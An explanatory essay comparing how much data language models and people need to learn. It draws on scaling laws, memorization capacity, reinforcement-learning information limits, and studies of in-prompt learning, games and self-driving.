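| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 29 billion | 60 trillion | 0.05% |

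Needing trillions of tokens is therefore evidence against memorization. The small GPT-2 model had enough capacity to store its training text three times over. Models trained on trillions of tokens can store only a tiny fraction of their text, so most of what they gain from the extra text must be something other than copies of it.

Morris and colleagues observed the change in models they trained on ordinary text. Adding text did not improve a model's predictions of new passages until the training set exceeded the model's capacity, when those predictions began to improve rapidly. One theory is that a model without room to store each example separately has to keep what the examples have in common.

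The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is approximate. The random-string experiments used models of at most 20 million parameters, and they give a lower bound on capacity because training may not find the most compact way to store the data. A similar test in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8 bits per parameter. But the conclusion would hold even if every bit of every parameter stored training text. Developers commonly use 16 bits for each parameter, so 405 billion parameters can hold at most 6.5 trillion bits, about a ninth of the training text. The estimate for the text is also rough, because the web contains a lot of repetition. If the text contains half as much information as estimated, the 2.4 percent becomes 5 percent.

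Leading models may have more capacity to memorize than Llama. Patel's estimate of 5 trillion parameters implies a capacity of 18 trillion bits, enough to store 11 percent of a 40-trillion-token training set.

### What could still fit

Even 2.4 percent of 15 trillion tokens is about 270 billion words, which is 60 times the length of English Wikipedia and nearly 700 times what a keen reader has heard and read by the age of twenty. A model that had stored that much text could answer many exam questions from memory. The capacity argument rules out a model that has stored all of its training text, but it can't show whether a particular answer was memorized.

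It also can't rule out a model that stores fragments and recombines them. Fragments take up little space, because one stock phrase, proof step or piece of code can serve in thousands of passages. It is hard to say, though, how this would differ from understanding. A model that could only paste long passages together would fail whenever a problem needed something that none of them contained. But if the fragments are as small as words and grammatical patterns, and the model combines them correctly in new situations, it is doing much the same thing as a human speaker. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that storing rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of them.

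Having room to memorize doesn't force a learner to do so. The brain, with its 100 trillion connections, has far more room per token of language than any model in the table, yet people remember very little of what they hear word for word. Something besides a shortage of room may therefore make learners generalize. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the writer Gwern Branwen speculates that enormous networks trained in a very different way could learn as people do, generalizing well from small, varied datasets and memorizing little, though he rates the idea "unlikely".

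### Rare facts and the long tail

Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday or the name of a village in Peru, don't follow from any rule, so a learner has to see each one at least once to know it. Most of these facts are rare. Many kinds of data roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common item appears a tenth as often as the most common one, the hundredth a hundredth as often, and so on.

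Suppose there are 50,000 such facts and their frequencies follow this law. The most common fact accounts for about 1 in 11 mentions, the thousandth for 1 in 11,400 and the last for 1 in 570,000. A perfect learner, which remembers everything after one exposure, would still have to read about 570,000 mentions before it could expect to meet the rarest fact, 50 times as many as for the thousandth. A learner that needs ten exposures has to read ten times as much. For both learners, learning twice as many of the facts takes about twice as much text.

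A model trained to recall obscure facts needs a huge amount of text, however good its comprehension. If it also needs 10 to 1,000 exposures to store a fact that a person learns from one, this slow storage could multiply the text needed for such facts by 10 to 1,000. That is a large part of the data gap, but smaller than most of the ratios people quote.

Memorizing also makes a learner more accurate in this situation, as Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved for learners that sort things into categories. Feldman defines memorization by comparing two training runs, one on the full set of examples $S$ and one on the same set without example $i$:

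$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{label } i \text{ correct after training on } S] - \Pr[\text{label } i \text{ correct after training on } S \text{ without } i]$$

If the difference is large, the learner gets the example right only because it has seen it.

Imagine a program that is learning to recognize birds and has seen one photograph of a very odd one. The bird may be a freak that will never appear again, in which case remembering it is useless. Or it may belong to an uncommon species that will turn up again now and then, in which case remembering it will pay off. A single photograph isn't enough to tell which. Because a long tail contains so many uncommon species, a program that ignores every odd bird will make many avoidable mistakes. Feldman's theorem puts a price on this:

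$$\text{error} \ge \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of one-off examples that the learner gets wrong}$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a kind of thing that has appeared exactly once in the training data. Feldman considers 50,000 kinds of thing that follow Zipf's law and 50,000 training examples. About 17 percent of the examples are the only ones of their kind. In a task with ten categories, the best possible error rate is about 15 percent, and a learner that does not store these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

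The theorem assumes that the learner can't work out the odd example's category from the other examples. Where a rule covers every case, as in arithmetic, storing individual sums wastes space. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also cautions that it is unclear how well such theoretical results apply to typical datasets. But text is full of names, dates and idioms, and a model that stored none of them would predict text badly. Memorized examples in a model are therefore no evidence that it hasn't also learned general rules.

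### How much each learner ends up knowing

People and models may also end up knowing very different amounts, though the pessimistic argument assumes they reach a comparable level. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) gives a best guess of 12.5 million bits for what an adult has learned about English, with a range from 0.8 million to 41 million. About 12 million of those bits are the meanings of some 40,000 words and idioms, at 300 bits each. The sounds of the words take another 400,000 bits, their frequencies 80,000, and syntax only about 700. That fits with the BabyLM results, in which models learned most of the grammar from far less text than they needed for knowledge of the world.

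At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B could store over 100,000 times as much as that. Its training text was about 84,000 times as long as the language that an average person receives by age twenty. So the two learners could be retaining similar amounts from each token:

$$\text{person: } \frac{12.5 \text{ million bits}}{180 \text{ million tokens}} \approx 0.07 \qquad \text{model: } \frac{1.5 \text{ trillion bits}}{15 \text{ trillion tokens}} \approx 0.1$$

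By this measure, the model is no less efficient than the person. But the person's figure covers only knowledge of the language itself, not what people learn through it, such as history or how to file a tax return. Mollica and Piantadosi mention an older and disputed estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer that human memory has a working capacity of about a billion bits. If half of that came through language, a person would retain nearly 3 bits per token, about 30 times the model's maximum.

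The comparison is too uncertain to show which learner learns more per token, but it does show that some of the extra text gives models extra knowledge. A leading model can discuss tax law, medieval poetry and the side effects of thousands of drugs in dozens of languages, and no one could learn all that from 400 million words.

### A proof that nobody had written

A more direct test is to give a model a problem whose answer can't be in its training text. Unsolved problems in mathematics are ideal for this, because nobody has written down the answer and a computer can check the model's answer.

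On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that separate checks of all 175,187 files found no errors.

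Claude can't have recited this proof of the Riemann hypothesis from memory, because no earlier proof existed. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had been writing a different one without AI, but he says his 940-page draft is far from ready (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Claude may have assembled the proof from stored fragments. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites an expert in *Quanta Magazine* who said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. But mathematicians also build proofs from existing results. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March that a proof would almost certainly require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If recombination includes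 finding a connection that everyone had missed since 1859, it does not distinguish models from people.

Alpöge, who had prepared for the problem since his student days, guided Claude repeatedly over months. He set the direction, which was to combine two ideas that had already worked together in a much simpler setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. By his account, Claude then contributed dozens of surprising steps and was far ahead of him towards the end. So the proof is evidence of what a model can do under expert direction. The hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 are better evidence of what models can do with less help, since Torres reports that most of them came from a single prompt.

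These results refute the claim that a learner trained on trillions of tokens can only memorize, but they don't show that it generalizes equally well in every subject. In mathematics, a program can check each attempt, so a model can try many approaches and discard the failures. Williams raises the possibility that such ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

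### What the inference can still claim

Good evidence supports a weaker version of the inference. Models often learn information only in the form in which it appears in their training data, and then need more data to learn the same information in another form.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models from scratch on English and Arabic text that included 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They controlled how often each fact appeared in each language, from never to about 1,000 times, and measured how much reading a fact in one language helped a model answer questions about it in the other. For a model with 360 million parameters, reading a fact once in the other language helped only 0.9 percent as much as reading it once in the language of the question. For a model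 with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9 percent. A bilingual person who learns a fact in one language can normally use it in both.

Gaber and colleagues tested whether differences in grammar or script were responsible by making two copies of English that were identical except for the number assigned to each token. Facts still did not carry over from one copy to the other, even in models with 7 billion parameters. The models had learned the same structure twice without matching up the two versions. When the researchers forced each pair of matching tokens to share half of their internal representation, the value of an exposure in the other copy rose to 83 percent.

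This is a harsh test because the models had only text, while a bilingual child who hears two words for the same cup can see that they mean the same thing. The models were also much smaller than leading models, and transfer between real languages improved with size. But the two copies of English had exactly the same structure, so the models had the information they needed to match them and did not use it. A learner that fails to generalize in this way needs more data, because it has to read each fact many times in every language.

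The inference also has some force for rare knowledge. Lu and Zhang compared models that differed only in the numerical precision used in training. The models' losses on web text were within about 2 percent of each other, but those trained at lower precision needed 1.5 times as many exposures to learn a fact. A low average loss or a high score on familiar questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle a subject that rarely appears in its training text. The model may well lack facts about that subject that a person would have picked up from a single conversation. That is a real limitation, but it comes from slow storage and gaps in coverage, and a model can have both and still reason.

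## How many examples a trained model needs to learn something new

A model's first training run happens once, much like a person's childhood and education. After that, the practical question is how many examples the model needs to learn the next skill, so the fair comparison is between a trained model and an educated adult. Patel thinks the model still needs far more examples, which is one reason he doubts that evolution explains the data gap. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he points out that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

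A trained model can learn something new from its prompt or from further training, which changes its parameters. It needs far fewer examples when it learns from the prompt.

### Learning from the prompt

Leading models can often learn an invented notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar software interface correctly after reading its documentation once. Amodei told Patel that models are very good at learning within a prompt of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words.

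Testing how well a trained model learns something new requires material it can't have seen in training. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. They gave models a grammar book and other reference material, then asked for translations. The best model scored 45.8 out of 100 when translating into Kalamang, while a person who had studied the same material scored 57. A year later, Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 Pro translated into Kalamang about as well as that person. Seth Aycock and colleagues then found that nearly all the benefit came from the book's translated example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar.

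ARC-AGI-3, a newer test, uses no language. It is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the goal as well as the rules. Chollet (2026) reports that people could solve every game, while leading models scored below 1 percent in March 2026. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37 percent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers 2m to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

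Those scores exaggerate the difference. The benchmark divides the human baseline's number of actions by the player's and squares the result, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline to finish a level gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. The baseline was also demanding. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it was originally the second-best person's performance, which proved too strict in at least one level where an unlucky early choice ruled out a good score.

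Models have since improved a great deal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* finds that, on the levels the model completed, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution. This is good evidence that a trained model can learn an unfamiliar task from as little experience as a person. It doesn't show that the model can do so reliably, because the comparison leaves out the levels it failed, which may be the ones whose rules it couldn't work out.

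### People and models with the same material

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, gave people and models the same lesson. They invented rankings of five famous Americans by skill at chess, for example with Lincoln better than Einstein and Einstein better than Kennedy. Learners repeatedly saw eight true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, with the correct answers. Three models with about 70 billion parameters learned the statements either from a prompt or through further training.

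| Learner | Repetitions needed to pass 90% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Models, from the prompt | 2 |
| People | 10 |
| Models, through further training | 35 |

Further training took 3.5 times as many repetitions as people needed, far less than a ten-thousandfold gap. The ratio depends on the training settings, comes from a very short lesson, and excludes the 18 of 72 people who never learned the statements well enough to continue.

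The difference was larger when Han and McClelland tested what followed from the statements. The further-trained models did no better than chance on reversed statements, such as judging whether Einstein is better than Lincoln after learning that Lincoln is better than Einstein. Their overall accuracy was 73 to 79 percent, depending on the ranking, compared with 86 to 90 percent for people. Models that had the lesson in their prompt were more accurate, though still less accurate than people, and they did worse when the ranking put Elvis Presley above Einstein.

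The most successful participants rearranged the statements into a single ranked list without being told to. When Han and McClelland put a similar list in the prompt, the models performed as well as those participants. The models could use a good summary of what they had learned but didn't produce one on their own. The models tested were from 2023 and 2024, and today's reasoning models may be more likely to write such a list before answering.

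The examples also affect whether a learner finds a rule at all. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) compared 530 people with small networks of the type used in language models. Each learner saw a ring of pictures and numbers, with one of the pictures repeated in the middle, and had to give a number. The correct number was always three places clockwise from the matching picture in the ring. A learner could discover this rule or memorize which number went with each picture.

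People who saw many different pictures learned the rule and scored 86 percent on new ones, but they remembered almost none of the individual pairs. People who mostly saw the same few pictures remembered 97 percent of the pairs but scored only 17 percent on new pictures, where guessing would score 10 percent. The networks showed the same pattern more strongly. With a mixture of varied and repeated pictures, 17 of 50 people and 31 of 50 networks learned both the rule and the pairs.

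People given repetitive examples also memorized, which counts against treating memorization as something only machines do. The study doesn't compare sample efficiency, because the networks started from random parameters and trained for thousands of steps. People did better with the rule if they saw the varied examples first, and this order didn't weaken their memory for the pairs. The networks clearly differed in this respect, since those that learned the rule first forgot it while memorizing the pairs.

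### Keeping what the prompt taught

That kind of forgetting makes it hard for a model to accumulate skills one at a time. A model also doesn't keep what it learns from a prompt, so it starts each new session without that knowledge. Developers can save notes and insert them into later prompts, but the notes take up space, and the model has to reread them every time, whereas an employee doesn't have to reread a year of notes every morning.

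Russin, in *PNAS*, describes learning in the parameters as better for retention than learning from a prompt, but worse at combining familiar parts in new ways. An ideal learner would learn flexibly from the prompt and then store what it learned permanently.

Researchers are trying to build models that keep learning while in use. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training*, Tandon and colleagues (2025) trained a model to absorb a long document through small updates to its parameters as it read. With 3 billion parameters, the model predicted long texts about as well as an ordinary model that kept the whole text available. But it was much worse at retrieving a particular detail from earlier in the text, and it discarded the updates before starting the next document. The method stores the gist of a prompt in the model's parameters, but it does not yet let a model learn a job over several months.

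Until something like that works, a company that wants a model to have a skill permanently has to train the model. Patel's evidence is strongest on this point. He describes developers hiring at least hundreds of experts for each skill to write example solutions and grading criteria and explain their reasoning. Some job advertisements are for people who convert old documents into polished Word files. Suppliers of this material earn billions of dollars a year.

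Models also practise each task far more than a student, who might do a textbook problem once or twice. A common form of reinforcement learning has the model attempt each problem hundreds to thousands of times. Developers probably wouldn't spend billions on data if they knew how to teach these skills with a few examples, although they may buy more than is necessary because customers want reliable products.

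### How little a pass or a fail reveals

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts partly because each attempt may produce only one score. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ and the score is simply pass or fail, the most information that the score can carry, on average, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail result provides the most information, 1 bit on average, when the model succeeds half the time. If the model nearly always fails, another failure provides almost no information.

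The philosopher Toby Ord compares this with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025). A pretraining token can provide up to 16 bits of information at the start, when the model cannot yet predict the next token, and about 3 bits for most of the run. An attempt at a hard reasoning problem takes at least 10,000 tokens, so even a score that provides a full bit gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. The table extends the comparison to lower success rates.

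| Success rate | Most information per attempt, in bits | Attempts per bit | Information per pretraining token, relative to each token of the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 30,000 times as much |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2 | 64,000 times |
| 1% | 0.081 | 12 | 370,000 times |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 | 2.6 million times |

For tasks that would take a person an hour or two, Ord suggests an attempt could use a million tokens. That would make every figure in the last column 100 times larger.

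In a November 2025 essay, Patel used similar arithmetic to explain why reinforcement learning can't start from an untrained model. Suppose the model has to complete "The capital of France is" from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Pretraining supplies the answer, which carries 16.6 bits of information. With reinforcement learning, the model would guess a token, be told it was wrong, and need about 100,000 guesses to produce "Paris".

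These figures are upper limits, and Ord warns that a model may learn much less from either method. Graders can also give partial credit, which adds information. More importantly, bits differ in value, since knowing whether a solution worked is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web page.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) builds on this last point. Reinforcement learning often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand training steps. It sometimes produces large gains within ten steps, in which pretraining achieves almost nothing, though each step can draw on a large batch of attempts, so ten steps may still involve thousands of scores. The proposed explanation is that every bit from a score concerns the task, while most of the bits in pretraining concern incidental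 choices of words. Training a model to reproduce its own successful attempts token by token provides far more bits than the scores do but works less well, which suggests that the quantity of information is not all that matters.

A model can learn a skill from a few bits of information only if it is already close to having that skill. Picking the best of 1,000 approaches it already knows takes about 10 bits, whereas learning English from scratch takes millions. Developers therefore often give the model examples similar to the task before reinforcement learning begins, so that some of its attempts succeed. This helps explain why they need so many experts, since much of the cost of teaching a new skill goes towards getting the model to its first successes.

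People also learn much more from an attempt than its score. Someone whose first company fails has seen which customers left and which hires went wrong, and can use that next time. Reinforcement learning on the final outcome treats the whole episode as one failure. The low figures in the table describe this way of training, so they don't limit what a better method could learn from the same experience.

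### Is the training meant to teach each skill?

Patel asked Amodei why developers build a practice environment for every office program if models are becoming good at learning as they go. Amodei replied that the goal isn't to cover every skill, and compared the approach to early pretraining. GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of mostly literary text and generalized poorly to other kinds. General abilities began to appear only with GPT-2, which trained on a broad sample of the web. Reinforcement learning started with mathematics contests, then moved to code, and now covers many other tasks. Amodei expects this variety to have the same effect, and says that improvement on tasks with checkable answers already carries over to tasks without them.

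Ord expects less of this. He suspects that reinforcement learning makes models much better at the tasks developers train them on but helps little with other tasks. When DeepMind trained agents on Atari games, learning one game usually made it harder for an agent to learn another.

The picture experiment gives Amodei's view some support, because varied examples led both people and networks to find the rule. GPT-6 Astra's efficiency on unfamiliar games also supports it, unless OpenAI had trained the model on very similar ones. But neither result shows how much practice with spreadsheets helps a model learn accounting. A better test would compare how many examples a model needs for its tenth skill and for its thousandth. If Amodei is right, the number should fall steadily as the model learns more skills, and what Patel's hundreds of experts teach it would also help it learn other things.

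### Two hours of Atari

In some video games, programs already do well with no more practice than a person gets. In *EfficientZero V2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a program separately on each of 26 Atari games for 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play. The professional tester whose scores serve as the human standard reportedly practised each game for about as long. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the tester's score, the program's mean score across the games was 2.43 and its median was 1.29.

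The average is high partly because of a few games. The program scored nearly 14 on Breakout and over 12 on Demon Attack, which reward fast reactions. People still did better in 11 of the 26 games, sometimes by a wide margin. In Private Eye, a detective game with long delays between rewards, the person scored 69,571 points and the program about 100. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the program scored zero. Its results in the other 15 games are remarkable because it starts with random parameters, whereas people start with useful expectations about roads and keys.

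The program is efficient because it learns a model that predicts how the game will respond. Before each action, it simulates possible moves in this model to estimate where they would lead. It also goes back over old experience with the latest version of the model, so it can learn from the same two hours of play repeatedly.

Minecraft is harder, and machines are much further behind humans there. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond, using around 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier program called Dreamer learned to find diamonds without any human examples, but this took up to 100 million steps of play. At 20 steps a second, that is 58 days without a break.

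Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained its successor, Dreamer 4, without letting it play the real game. Dreamer 4 learned to simulate Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, more than a year of full-time work, and then practised inside its own simulation. It beat an earlier program that had used about 100 times as much data, but it found a diamond in only 0.7 percent of hour-long games. Its sample efficiency is much better than the earlier program's but still far below a person's.

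Machines might need less practice if they first learn from video. When Hafner and colleagues removed the record of the players' mouse and keyboard actions from all but 100 hours of video, the simulator still predicted the effects of actions almost as well. Most of what it learned about the game came from the video alone, and it needed relatively little data on actions to connect this to the controls.

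Byrnes argues that imagined practice should be included in the count. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, trained on about 40 million games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and simulated the rest, he says, the 40 million would still matter for understanding how it learned. People can't add that much imagined practice to their experience, because someone replaying a game mentally isn't paying attention to much else. In his view, training a model on imagined practice is useful when real data is scarce but tells us little about how people learn.

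I think he is right about the comparison with people, but his point doesn't change the sample count. Imagined games are a form of computation because they contain no information about the real game that the program didn't already have. EfficientZero V2 learned from two hours of data, but it also did far more imaginary practice than a person could consciously do in that time, so its success doesn't show that it learns the way people do.

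### Twenty hours at the wheel

The contrast seems starkest in driving. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, which at 30 miles an hour is 600 miles. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its supervised system switched on.

The teenager's 16 years of earlier experience add about 76,000 waking hours, counted as in the calculations about sight. *The data black hole at the center of AI* says that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data even when those years count. At 30 miles an hour, the mileage gives a mixed result:

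| Company | Hours driven | Compared with 20 hours of practice | Compared with 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 330,000 times as much | 88 times |
| Tesla | 330 million | 17 million times | 4,400 times |

Patel's figure fits Tesla but is too high for Waymo, unless simulated driving counts. Waymo has trained its system on billions of simulated miles, and counting 2 billion of them would raise its multiple from 88 to nearly 1,000.

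Total miles driven is also a poor measure of how many miles a system needs to learn to drive. Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver when its total was far lower. Some of the miles are needed only to measure safety. There is roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven on American roads, so a company has to drive many times that far to show that its cars do better. The standard is also higher than for a new driver, because a company with thousands of identical cars can't accept the few scrapes that parents would.

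None of this answers Byrnes's point that no existing general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive the way a teenager does. Similarly, Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough to teach AI systems complex, open-ended tasks. The person has a lifetime of experience handling objects, and developers don't yet know how to give a robot the equivalent.

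Self-driving systems are also limited because the model has to fit in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has about 3,000 times as many connections, though this is only a rough comparison because a connection isn't equivalent to a parameter. Smaller models generally need more data to reach the same performance, so self-driving systems may need some of those millions of miles because the car's computer limits the size of the model.

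## Whether larger models and more computation can replace data

If larger models need less data than small ones, people may learn from little data mainly because their brains are larger than any language model. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, about 20 times the 5 trillion parameters that Patel attributes to a leading model. If size is the main reason, developers could close the data gap by building bigger models. They could also use extra computation in other ways, such as training on the same text many times.

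### A formula for size and data

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known scaling law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the final losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

As before, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from having too little text. $A$ and $B$ set how large these terms are, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

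Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. The compute-optimal choice, which gives the lowest loss, is about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It took as much computation to train as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times larger but was trained on about a quarter as much text. On exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0.

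The published constants contained errors. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the points in a graph and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the predictions noticeably worse. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted DeepMind's other estimates. The new fit gives about 20. Its exponents are $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$, and the other constants are roughly $A = 482$, $B = 2{,}085$ and $E = 1.82$.

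For Chinchilla, the penalty for size is 0.081 and the penalty for data is 0.075, so the total loss is about 1.97.

### The most that size can save

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data as a compute-optimal one. We can check this with the formula.

Suppose a developer increases $N$ by 1 percent and reduces $D$ by 1 percent, which leaves the computation unchanged. The penalty for size falls by $\alpha$ percent of its value, and the penalty for data rises by $\beta$ percent of its value. At the compute-optimal point these changes cancel:

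$$\alpha\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Now make the model infinitely large, so that the penalty for size disappears, and reduce the text to $D'$ tokens until the loss is back where it started. The penalty for data has to equal the two old penalties combined:

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

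The saving depends only on the exponents, so it is the same for compute-optimal models of every size. It is a factor of 8.5 with the original exponents and 7.1 with the corrected ones. The exponents in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) also give 7.1, and those in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) give 8.5. Patel's "about ten" slightly overstates the saving from larger models.

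Most of this saving cannot be achieved in practice because the required model size grows so quickly. The table uses the original rounded exponents and starts from a compute-optimal model.

| Reduction in text | Increase in parameters | Increase in training computation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 12 times | 3.1 times |
| 6 times | 100 times | 17 times |
| 8 times | 12,000 times | 1,500 times |

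A relatively small increase in model size can make up for halving the training text, but making up for an eightfold reduction would require a model with a billion parameters to grow to 12 trillion. With the corrected exponents, no model would be large enough to make up for the eightfold reduction.

### Small models that read too much

The limit of 7 to 8.5 applies only to compute-optimal models, and developers often choose a different ratio of training tokens to parameters on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter is best for a fixed training budget, but that this ratio doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A small model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter takes little compute to run.

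Llama 3.1 8B is an extreme case. It has 8 billion parameters and read 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Most of its avoidable loss comes from its small size, so making it larger would save much more text. How much depends heavily on which constants we use:

| Constants | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Most that size can save, compute-optimal model | Most that size can save, 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens |
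|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times | 55 times |
| Original, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times | 78 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times | 166 times |

Much of the factor of 166 comes from reversing Meta's choice of a small model. By the corrected formula, a model with 34 billion parameters could reach the same loss on 645 billion tokens, which is 23 times less text, and training it would take less than a fifth of the computation. The remaining factor of 7.1 comes from making the model larger than this compute-optimal size.

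Part of the data gap for small models therefore results from a business decision and is weak evidence of how much data networks need. But even an infinitely large model would need 90 to 270 billion tokens to match Llama 3.1 8B, which is 500 to 1,500 times as much language as an average person has received by age twenty.

### Is the brain efficient because it is large?

According to the formula, growing a compute-optimal model from 5 trillion to 100 trillion parameters could reduce the text it needs by a factor of 4 to 4.5. Growing it to 150 trillion parameters, to match some people's estimate of the number of connections in the brain, would raise that factor to between 4.5 and 5.

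The formula also predicts that a brain-sized network, with 100 trillion parameters, would have a loss of 3.82 if trained on 180 million tokens, as much language as a person receives. A compute-optimal model with about 50 million parameters, less than half the size of the smallest GPT-2, could reach the same loss on 1.3 billion tokens. Nearly all of the large network's parameters would add little, since a network with a thousandth as many would have a loss of 3.88 on the same data.

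These numbers lie far outside the range of the experiments, and loss is a poor basis for comparing models with people. Gwern Branwen points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, though people are much better at nearly everything else they do with language. A person might have learned what matters from 180 million tokens and still have a higher loss than a small model. So the calculation doesn't rule out a role for brain size, but it does show that the way today's models improve with size gives no reason to expect a brain-sized one to be thousands of times more sample-efficient.

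Equating connections with parameters is also doubtful. Gwern notes that many researchers read the neuroscience as implying that one connection is equivalent to thousands of parameters, which would make the brain larger than the comparison suggests. But GPT-3 has less than a five-hundredth as many parameters as the brain has connections, and it seems to hold far more than a five-hundredth as much knowledge as a person. Counting each connection as thousands of parameters makes this even harder to explain.

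Animals and surgical patients also provide some evidence against the idea that people learn efficiently because their brains have so many connections. Ravens and parrots have small brains but behave with an intelligence close to that of chimpanzees. Children can recover remarkably well after surgeons remove or disconnect half of the brain, if the surgery happens early enough. However, a brain with many more connections than it needs might lose half of them without much effect.

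### Gwern's proposal

Gwern suspects that size would matter much more if developers trained networks differently. In his view, ordinary training moves a network to the nearest set of parameters that predicts well. That solution tends to rely on memorized text and superficial regularities. A simpler solution that generalizes much better may exist much farther away, but ordinary training does not push the network toward it.

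He proposes training a network with more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, would repeatedly rise very high and then fall. A high rate would throw the network out of its current solution (the "catapulting" of the title), and a low rate would let it settle into a new one. He thinks the network needs to be this large because extra parameters open up paths between distant solutions.

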